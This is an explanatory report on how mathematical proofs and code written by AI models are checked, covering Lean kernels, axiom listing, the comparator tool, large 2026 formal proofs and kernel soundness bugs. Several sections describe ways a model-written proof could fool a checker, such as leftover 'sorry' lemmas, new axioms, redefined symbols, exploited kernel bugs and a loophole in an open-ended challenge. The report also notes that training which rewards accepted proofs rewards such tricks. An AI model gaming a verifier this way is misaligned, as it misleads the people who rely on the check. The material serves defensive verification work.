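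In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug. The other two methods combine the model with established tools. In fuzzing, the model writes the checks. In *symbolic execution*, a tool treats the input as unknown quantities, works out the conditions under which the program takes each path, and uses a solver to look for values that break a rule.

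| Method | Bugs found in the blind trials (of 21) | Bugs found in the informed trials (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Each method had three runs per bug and got credit if any run succeeded. The score of 13 overstates how well symbolic execution did, because the model found those bugs while reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best. Knowing the rule almost doubled the score for code review and raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the software was supposed to do. Knowing the rule barely helped fuzzing, presumably because the fuzzer still had to generate one of the rare inputs that break it.

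The researchers used a deterministic check to grade the results. They ran each input the model submitted on the code before and after the bug was repaired, and counted the bug as found if the outputs differed. This works only for a bug that someone has already repaired. The model could also submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers assumed that a successful one reflected correct reasoning about the rule.

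Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, points out that the set of bugs is small and that newer models have memorized some of them. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, and memorization may explain part of that improvement. It is a less likely explanation for the 316 other bugs that turned up during the study. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers.

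A fixed check can still confirm a new logic bug if the bug breaks a rule that has already been stated precisely. For example, Rust guarantees that programs which avoid its "unsafe" features never use memory they have already released. Claude found a five-line program that breaks this guarantee even though the compiler accepts it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Miri, a tool that detects forbidden memory operations in Rust programs, flags the error. The researcher Nicholas Carlini still asked experienced Rust developers to verify the example before he filed it, because he is not a Rust expert. Designers can also build an oracle for one class of logic bug. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents this approach for flaws that bypass site isolation, the barrier that browsers put between websites.

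Most logic flaws have no ready-made rule to check them against, so a fixed check isn't always available. Suppose a model reports that a payroll program lets managers see the salaries of people in other departments. Anyone can rerun the request and see the salaries appear, but that doesn't show whether the company meant to allow it, so someone at the company has to decide. If they decide that managers may see only their own department's salaries, a developer can turn that rule into a test and run it on every later version of the program.

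## How are mathematical proofs written by models checked?

A theorem states exactly what its proof must establish, so checking a proof doesn't require anyone to settle the rule first, as checking the payroll program did. OpenAI and Anthropic both used the proof assistant Lean for the formal proofs their models wrote in 2026.

### One proof's path through Lean

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The model might write:

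```
theorem reorder (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" leads to a proof of "q and p". The indented lines are *tactics*, commands that work on the *goal*, which is what remains to be proved. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares this to a debugging session, in which each command changes the state on the screen. `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and p. The second half of h proves q, and the first half proves p.

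Lean's front end reads this text, runs the tactics and assembles a *proof term*:

```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

A proof term is a small program. This one takes p, q and h and returns a proof of "q and p". In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is a value of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a function that needs a number isn't given text. Since h proves "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. The rule `And.intro` combines these two proofs, in that order, into a proof of "q and p". The result has the type that the first line requires, so the kernel accepts it.

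The kernel checks the term, not the tactics that produced it. The term doesn't record whether a person or a model wrote the tactics, or how many attempts failed first. Another model might write the whole proof as `⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which the front end turns into the same term. A third might use a library theorem and get a different term, which the kernel would also accept. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that, in principle, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is correct. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), this means in practice that a person has to check the short formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem but not the hundreds of pages of argument.

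If the model had swapped the last two lines, Lean would have reported a type mismatch for each of them. In the first, `h.left` has type p but the goal is q. Each message gives the line, what the model supplied and what the goal required, so the model can use this information in its next attempt. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, offers a checking service whose replies other programs can read. Each reply contains lists of errors and a field called "okay", which is false if the proof is rejected. The service has separate messages for a changed statement, a forbidden axiom and a leftover `sorry`, the word that Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

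Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a file its model Claude was working on failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors. Claude worked out that Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, uses the name Gamma for both a function on complex numbers and a family of groups. Claude planned either to use a different notation or to write the longer, unambiguous name.

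An error message seldom shows whether the theorem is false. For example, the reordered proof above fails although the theorem is true. The tactic `decide` is an exception because it settles some statements by computing them. It proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. If a model uses it to try to prove that 1 is not equal to 1, Lean reports that the proposition is false, which means that no further attempt can succeed.

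### Honest and malicious proofs

A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs. For example, users can write their own tactics, which Lean runs while it builds the file. Such a program can delete files on the user's computer or change what a symbol means.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, explains how far to trust a proof and distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. The writer of an honest proof is trying to produce a valid one. The proof and its tactics may contain mistakes, but they contain no code whose only purpose is to bypass the system, such as a setting that switches off the kernel's check. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

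The stricter checks are a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Breitner develops Lean and would probably have heard of a clear case. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards any trick that gets a false one accepted. Nobody can search millions of lines for such tricks, while running the stricter checks takes comparatively little effort.

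### Four levels of checking

In everyday work, a Lean user looks for two blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor. They mean that the front end has successfully interpreted the statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of it. They don't appear if the proof is unfinished or Lean is still checking it in the background. They also protect against accidental bugs in tactics, because the kernel rejects the faulty terms these produce.

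The marks don't show whether the lemmas behind a theorem have proofs. If a model proves a theorem in three lines from a lemma called `hard_part`, and the entire proof of `hard_part` is `sorry`, the theorem still gets its blue marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) even shows them beside a supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that uses a bug Lean's developers have since fixed.

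The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, would expose the missing proof of `hard_part`. It lists every *axiom*, or statement accepted without proof, on which the theorem depends, including those used in its lemmas. Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`. A proper proof uses at most three axioms, all standard in Lean's logic:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
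- `Quot.sound` lets equivalent things count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.

Any other name in the list needs an explanation. A model could declare the theorem itself as a new axiom and then "prove" it in one line, but the list would show the new axiom. A name containing `_native` means that a compiled program did part of the calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler being correct.

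Both the blue marks and the axiom list depend on Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted. A program in the file can add a theorem to this record without sending it to the kernel, and a bug in how Lean processes several proofs at once can corrupt the record. `lean4checker` catches both problems by reading the compiled files in which Lean stores finished theorems and sending their proofs through the kernel again. It assumes that these files have a valid format, so an attacker could still fool it with an invalid one. It also doesn't protect against malicious code that took over the computer during the build.

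The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking a proof that may be malicious. The person who wants the proof writes a *challenge* file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model supplies a *solution* file with the same statement and a proof. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change, and exports the result as data. It then checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts the proof.

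Suppose a solution to the earlier example redefines the symbol ∧ to mean "or". Its first line looks the same but states a different theorem. Comparator rejects this solution because it compares the symbols' definitions.

With the option `--paranoid`, comparator also runs independently written kernels. The Lean Language Reference lists five kernels that now come with Lean, including two that their developers have formally verified. A false proof would have to pass every kernel in use. This precaution is worthwhile because the official kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

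Even then, the user must trust Lean's logic, comparator itself, the sandbox and the challenge file. The user must also avoid compiling the solution before running comparator, because the solution's code could alter the challenge.

When a Comparator challenge leaves part of the statement open, a person has to read how the solver defined that part. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solver has to define a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended definition is either "true" or "false", but Comparator also accepts the Riemann hypothesis itself as the definition, which makes the equivalence provable in one step.

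Lean's developers originally built comparator for a series of competitions in which language models submit proofs. Lean also runs a public leaderboard for AI formalisation that uses comparator to judge every entry automatically.

### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 papers with results from an internal model. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, counts about 45% of the papers as having some Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems and put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. The model spent an average of about three hours on each result, far less time than a referee usually needs for a paper.

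OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors, because more than half the papers had no Lean code, and three picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much larger than any single proof in that release. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal version with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. Much of that was presumably reasoning and failed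 attempts, which nobody had to check.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built with colleagues. It divides a large proof into a tree of statements. An agent can prove a statement by assuming the ones below it, while other agents prove those. Lean needs only the statements below to check the proof, so agents can work in parallel without recompiling everything after each change.

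To save effort, agents usually checked whether one another's statements were true as worded before working on them. But on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. The kernel, which is a deterministic checker, would have rejected any attempt to prove the lemma, so it couldn't have entered the finished proof, but the agents could have wasted days on it.

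When the platform marked the whole theorem "Proved" on 17 August, nobody had checked the proof from end to end. Separate checks can miss a circular argument. If the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, each proof passes on its own even though neither statement has been proved. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond the three standard axioms. The team then ran comparator, which confirmed the statement and sent the whole proof through the kernel again. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted every part.

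### What checking costs

Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof. He put the files in a sandbox, since unknown code might delete his own files. When he tried to compile them, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

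A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours if every core is busy throughout. A user in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) reports building Mathlib in 20 to 25 minutes on two laptops running Linux, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. A company can easily afford to check the Fermat proof, but most individual mathematicians can't check it unless they rent or borrow a large machine.

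Checking a proof with a proof assistant takes much less of reviewers' time than refereeing it by hand, because whoever submits the proof must spell out every step and a machine can reject a bad one. When Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. A prize offered in 1908 for proving the theorem attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year.

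Part of the computation is due to how the agents wrote the proof. Each theorem was a separate job, so agents often proved the same thing again. According to an assessment that Claude wrote for Anthropic, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of lines elsewhere, and more than 300 files restate the same basic lemma. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use, sometimes up to 2,000 times the default. Langley gives the checker's memory use and the need to repair proofs after a change as reasons why the contents of a proof matter in practice.

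Even an update to Lean can force such repairs. Moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. Updates can also break very small projects. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website that AI models write, reports that 2 of its 26 Lean files stopped compiling under newer releases. One unchanged theorem also came to depend on an additional axiom, because the newer release used a different library proof of a minor fact. All the axioms were standard, so the theorem was still proved. To get the same verdict later, a team must record the exact versions of Lean and its libraries along with the proof.

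Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is an appeal to authority, and that mathematicians should still work through proofs until they are personally convinced. The Fermat proof is hard to work through because Anthropic published it without comments and many of its names are machine-generated. Friedman's objection is strong if the purpose of a proof is understanding, and more computing can't remove it. It matters less for a security proof, whose users mainly need to know that the program meets its specification.

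### The tests that nobody had run

Buzzard's post of 12 November 2026 gives four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a result:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Buzzard writes on the Xena Project blog that nobody had yet tested the OpenAI papers systematically. He knows of no reason to expect failures and nothing that prevents people from running the tests.

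A computer can do most of this work. Compiling the code answers the second question, comparator covers the third, and independent kernels greatly reduce the risk behind the fourth. The person running these checks needs a computer with enough memory and a trustworthy challenge file for each theorem, but doesn't need to understand the mathematics. Only a reader who knows both Lean and the paper's subject can answer the first question. Some of OpenAI's Lean files prove only an intermediate result.

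## How is code written or verified by models checked?

A theorem is stated exactly, but most programs have no exact specification, so developers usually check model-written code with methods that demand less than a proof. The usual checks are all fixed programs, but they differ in how much we learn about the code when it passes.

| Check | What passing establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
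| Compiling | The text is a legal program | Almost anything the program does |
| Type checking | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, such as text instead of a number | The values themselves |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Static analysis, if sound | One kind of fault, such as division by zero, cannot occur on any input | All other kinds of fault |
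| Solver-backed verifier, such as Dafny or Verus | The program meets its specification on every input | The specification, the verifier, the solver, the compiler |
| Proof in a proof assistant | The program meets its specification on every input, and a small kernel has checked each step | The specification, the kernel, any difference between the program in the proof and the one that runs |

The order is only approximate. Tests can check any result a developer cares about, but only on a few inputs. A sound static analysis covers every input but only one kind of fault, and few analysers provide one. In some languages, such as Rust, the compiler also checks types, whereas Python checks little more than grammar before it runs a program.

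Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" for several quite different guarantees. A buyer who hears the phrase should ask which program the proof covers and what it establishes about that program.

### One function, tested and proved

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, give a short function as an example. It comes from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and it counts the numbers in a range. The range starts at *lo*, goes up by *step* each time and stops before it reaches *hi*. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, the numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the count is 4. When *step* is positive and *lo* is less than *hi*, the function computes

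1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

and drops any remainder from the division. In the example, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4.

Each of the three numbers has 64 binary digits, so a tester has to choose from 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible inputs.

Suppose a model writes the same formula but does the subtraction in ordinary signed 64-bit numbers, which go no higher than about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The range from −5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁸ in steps of 1 contains 10¹⁹ numbers, so on most machines the subtraction would wrap around and the function would return about −8.4 × 10¹⁸. Tests that use only numbers below a million will always miss this mistake. Tests that draw *lo* and *hi* at random from all signed 64-bit numbers will find it quickly, because in about one pair in eight *hi* is far enough above *lo* to trigger it.

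Some mistakes are too rare for random tests to catch. When *step* is negative, the function has to reverse its sign. The lowest signed 64-bit number, −2⁶³, has no positive counterpart in that format, and C does not define what happens if a program tries to compute one. A function with this fault fails for only one value of *step*, which a random test would choose about once in 18 billion billion tries. The rarer a bug is, the more work ordinary random testing needs to find it, in direct proportion, according to Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*. CPython avoids both mistakes by using unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative but go twice as high.

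A proof leaves *lo*, *hi* and *step* as unknowns. The range contains the numbers lo + k × step that are less than *hi*, where k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For whole numbers, lo + k × step < hi means the same as k × step ≤ hi − 1 − lo. Since *step* is positive, this holds exactly when k is at most (hi − 1 − lo) / step, rounded down. So k runs from 0 to that number, and the count is that number plus one.

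The proof must also show that the computer's arithmetic matches ordinary arithmetic. Because *lo* is less than *hi*, *hi* − 1 − *lo* is never negative, and it is at most 2⁶⁴ − 2. An unsigned 64-bit number can hold this value, even after the function adds 1. The proof covers every input with a positive step and *lo* below *hi*. It fails for the version with signed numbers, because the difference can exceed their maximum of 2⁶³ − 1. The programmer can locate the bug from the part of the proof that fails.

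Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, line by line, and prove theorems about the copies. Before starting a proof, the agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The theorems cover every input to the copy, but only tests support the claim that the copy behaves like the original. By November 2026, a second agent had reviewed and accepted the work on 4,071 functions, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Writing about a similar project in *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say this kind of work is very good at finding bugs but does not yet establish that the code is correct.

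### Letting a solver fill in the steps

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into three parts: the implementation, the specification and the proof. In verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, the proof consists mostly of hints that the programmer writes inside the program. These hints do not affect how the program runs, and an SMT solver works out the remaining steps of the proof.

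Suppose a model's code counts the numbers in the range with a loop instead of a formula. The loop starts with a count of 0 and adds 1 as long as *lo* + count × *step* is less than *hi*. A solver can't follow the loop round by round, because the number of rounds depends on the input, so it needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before every round. The invariant might be that *lo* + *k* × *step* is less than *hi* for every *k* smaller than the count.

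The verifier then has three facts to establish, none of which mentions the number of rounds:

1. The invariant is true at the start. The count is 0, so there is no smaller k to consider.
2. A round keeps it true. The loop continues only if the next number is below *hi*, so adding 1 to the count is safe.
3. When the loop stops, the count is right. The next number is at least *hi*, and later numbers are larger still.

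The verifier must also prove that the loop ends, which follows from the distance to *hi* shrinking by at least 1 each round. If the model leaves out the invariant, Dafny will normally reject the program even though it is correct. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) observes that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write such hints, and describes dafny-annotator, a tool that uses a language model to propose them.

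Lean users have to supply more of the proof steps themselves, using tactics. *AlgoVeri* sets the same tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. It describes a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus, where a model has to write hints in a form the verifier accepts, and a "search barrier" in Lean, where the model has to find the steps that complete the proof.

DafnyBench measures how well models write the hints. Each task is a Dafny program with the hints removed, and the model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program, without changing the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, reports that the best model solved about 89% of the programs, and that about 96% were solved by at least one of the models tested.

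A team can reach the higher figure in practice by giving every program to every model and keeping whatever passes the verifier. If the verifier is sound, this adds no errors, unlike pooling the findings of several scanners.

A score of 96% leaves little room for improvement, and the tasks are fairly easy because the code and specification are already provided. According to the thesis, DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification, work in several languages or build proofs inside a large repository. For *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) collected 849 harder proof tasks from eight open-source systems written in Rust. The developers had already verified these systems with Verus, so every task has a solution.

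### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about software that people already use. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries. Its short test programs, called entry points, take any sequence of bytes and pass it to a library, for example as a file to read.

A fuzz test rests on the rule that no input should make the program fail. A fuzzer looks for inputs that break this rule, while Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove that there are none. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs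 under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

Using existing fuzz tests saved the researchers a lot of work on specifications. They did not have to find out what each library was for, because a program could convert each test into a formal property. Claude then wrote a proof of the property in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

They proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 14 times the length of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

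While working on the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The absence of crashes is a weak property, since a library that rejected every file would also have it. Two further results from the study concern what programs compute. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. It also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for part of Python, and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour.

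Python has no exact written definition, as Andrews and Zhang point out, so the researchers had to check that description against CPython. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. Up to about 850 programs gave different results, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but the evidence that the description matches real Python comes from a sample.

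### Why the proofs concern machine code

All the proofs about the 123 libraries concern compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Most of these libraries predate the tools for verified programming, and verifying the compiled code avoided having to rewrite them in a language designed for proofs.

It also removes the compiler from the trusted base. A compiler can turn correct source code into incorrect machine code, and a proof about the source would not reveal this. In an extreme example from Regehr (2026), a C compiler written by Claude mistranslated 14 of 101 programs in one random test and 5 of 101 in another. Standard compilers such as GCC and Clang are far more reliable, but they have bugs too. A program's supporting code can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a fuzzer exposed a buffer overflow in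 Lean's runtime, which a verified version of zlib relied on.

However, the theorem applies to only one compiled program. A new release of the library, or the same source compiled with a newer compiler, has different instructions and needs a new proof. When experts wrote proofs by hand, they could not realistically have kept up with a library that changes every month.

### What the theorems leave out

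The theorems describe a program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system. In this model the program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and it is *statically linked*, meaning it contains all the library code it needs. The theorems don't cover multiple threads, which can interfere with each other, or shared libraries loaded when a program starts, though real programs often use both. They also don't cover the occasional errors of real processors.

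The theorems also do not cover parts of a library that the chosen entry points never reach, or files of 64 MB or more. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies to the repaired code, and people who have not updated the library still have the bug. The figure of 239 counts only successes, since Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some entry points that it could not prove.

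The biggest gap is between the programs in the proofs and those that people run. The test programs include musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Zellic quotes, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the larger glibc dynamically. A bug in a library's C source would usually show up on RISC-V too, so the proofs are strong evidence about the source. But ordinary laptops and servers run different machine code, which no theorem in the study covers.

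### Proofs for x86 and ARM

Eight days after Anthropic's publication, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for x86, the design in most laptops and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that this is harder than for RISC-V because the x86 instruction set is much more complicated and glibc does a lot of work before a program's own code starts. During this startup, a plain C program with glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V.

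During start-up, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them branches. The version glibc used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because programmers wrote it by hand for speed.

Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and built their model of x86 in Lean. Their main proof covers a program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including start-up, memory allocation, input and output. It guarantees that every run reaching the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, such as what it can print.

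Zellic's result is a research preview with proofs about a few programs, so it is much narrower than Anthropic's, which covers 123 libraries. It also assumes a specific processor model, that the system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Like Anthropic's programs, Zellic's have one thread and are statically linked. But they contain the C library that most Linux users have, for the processor most of them use, so the work addresses the difficulty Anthropic left open.

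On 10 November, Google DeepMind published proofs about ARM machine code, the kind that runs on most phones. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) verifies security properties of `libsignal`, the code behind the messaging app Signal, without modifying it. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Proving this goes far beyond showing that the code doesn't crash. A fuzzer could hardly test it, because an attacker can read old messages without making the program fail.

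The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents wrote the proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it proved the approved specification.

### Are proofs too expensive?

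The traditional objection to formal verification is that it takes too much work. Galois, a company that has long worked on formal verification, concedes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs are extremely difficult to write even for experts and that the effort soon becomes prohibitive. Figures from before language models support this. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Theorem's *lf-lean* found a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person per year across well-known projects, including CompCert and seL4. At that rate, a program of 50,000 lines would take one person almost 20 years.

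Theorem then measured how much human work remained when models wrote the proofs. The models had to translate the 1,276 statements of a textbook on program verification from Rocq into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. They did 97% of them without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard, and the remaining 33 depended on those six. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the proofs alone would have taken people two and a half years, roughly 350 times as long.

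The ratio is probably too favourable for software in general. The two and a half years are an estimate, Theorem's business is verification, and the material came from a textbook. Translation also has an unusual advantage, because the original serves as the specification. Theorem wrote a program that generated the exact statement to prove for each of the 1,276 translations, so nobody had to write the statements individually. A company that wants a new payment system, for example, has no original to compare it with.

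Models that had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on never succeeded when there were more than nine dependencies. Theorem therefore gave them the earlier parts already translated and proved, leaving one new piece at a time. The proof assistant checked that the pieces fitted together, so the length of the whole chain no longer limited the models.

Other results from 2026 also show a large fall in the human effort that proofs require. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a compiler proof of 7,800 lines that took about 96 hours with a model, compared with months by hand. Six months later, Anthropic and Theorem took a few weeks to verify 239 entry points. These projects proved different things, so they don't give a precise rate of improvement, but those differences are far too small to explain the fall in effort.

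Proofs have not become shorter. Theorem's translation needed about 215,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of original text, or about 36 lines of proof per line, a much higher ratio than CompCert's. People used to spend their own time on every line of a proof, but now the main expense is computing. Kleppmann argues that models also make verification more necessary, because people can't review all the code that models write and would rather have the model prove the code correct than read it themselves.

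People still have to read whatever the kernel can't check. For `libsignal`, that is 26,000 lines, which is 1/250 the length of the proof but longer than many programs.

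## What happens when the checker itself is wrong?

Few people will ever read the 6.5 million lines of proof about `libsignal`, so trust in them depends on Lean's kernel. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a checker accept something false. Because a kernel is deterministic, a false proof that exploits such a bug will get through on every computer with the same version, and anyone can reuse it until the developers fix the kernel. An attacker facing a filter that fails at random 1% of the time, by contrast, has to start again with each attempt.

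A generator that makes more attempts is also more likely to trigger such a bug. Suppose one proof attempt in ten million triggers it. A mathematician who writes 10,000 proofs has a 0.1% chance of triggering it, while a group of agents that makes 100 million attempts will trigger it about ten times. Someone can also ask a model to look for bugs instead of waiting to trigger one by accident.

If a kernel accepts one false theorem, an attacker can use that theorem to prove any statement. For example, if it accepts a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. People who test kernels therefore try to make them accept a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof.

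### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura writes in his postmortem that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after this report. They released it in Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

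The two kernels had unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check the types of some arguments when it processed nested inductive types. An *inductive type* is a kind of data defined by the ways to build it, and a nested one contains itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. Nanoda checked those arguments but lacked a different check. The official kernel never checked one expression in the proof, so that expression could be one that nanoda wrongly accepted.

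De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's logic. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the kernel lean4lean, had drawn the same distinction in a 2023 discussion on the Lean Zulip chat. Proving that the kernel accepts only what Lean's logic proves would be one theorem, and proving that the logic doesn't prove False would be another. Carneiro worried more about errors in the kernel, because a big program leaves a lot of room for trivial ones.

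Ordinary Lean source can't trigger the July bug, because the front end catches the faulty expression. An attacker has to write a program that sends data straight to the kernel, so people checking their own work were safe. But according to Lean's release notes, an attacker could exploit the bug even through comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

### Five bugs in a month

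Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean, the bug could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. On 21 August, Lean 4.33.1 fixed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

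One of the August bugs made the results of the kernel's equality checks depend on the order in which it ran them. The kernel stored earlier results and combined them to decide later checks, so it could find two expressions equal after two other checks even though it would have found them unequal without those checks. The kernel was still deterministic, since the same file always led to the same checks in the same order. The repaired kernel stores the result for each pair of expressions separately.

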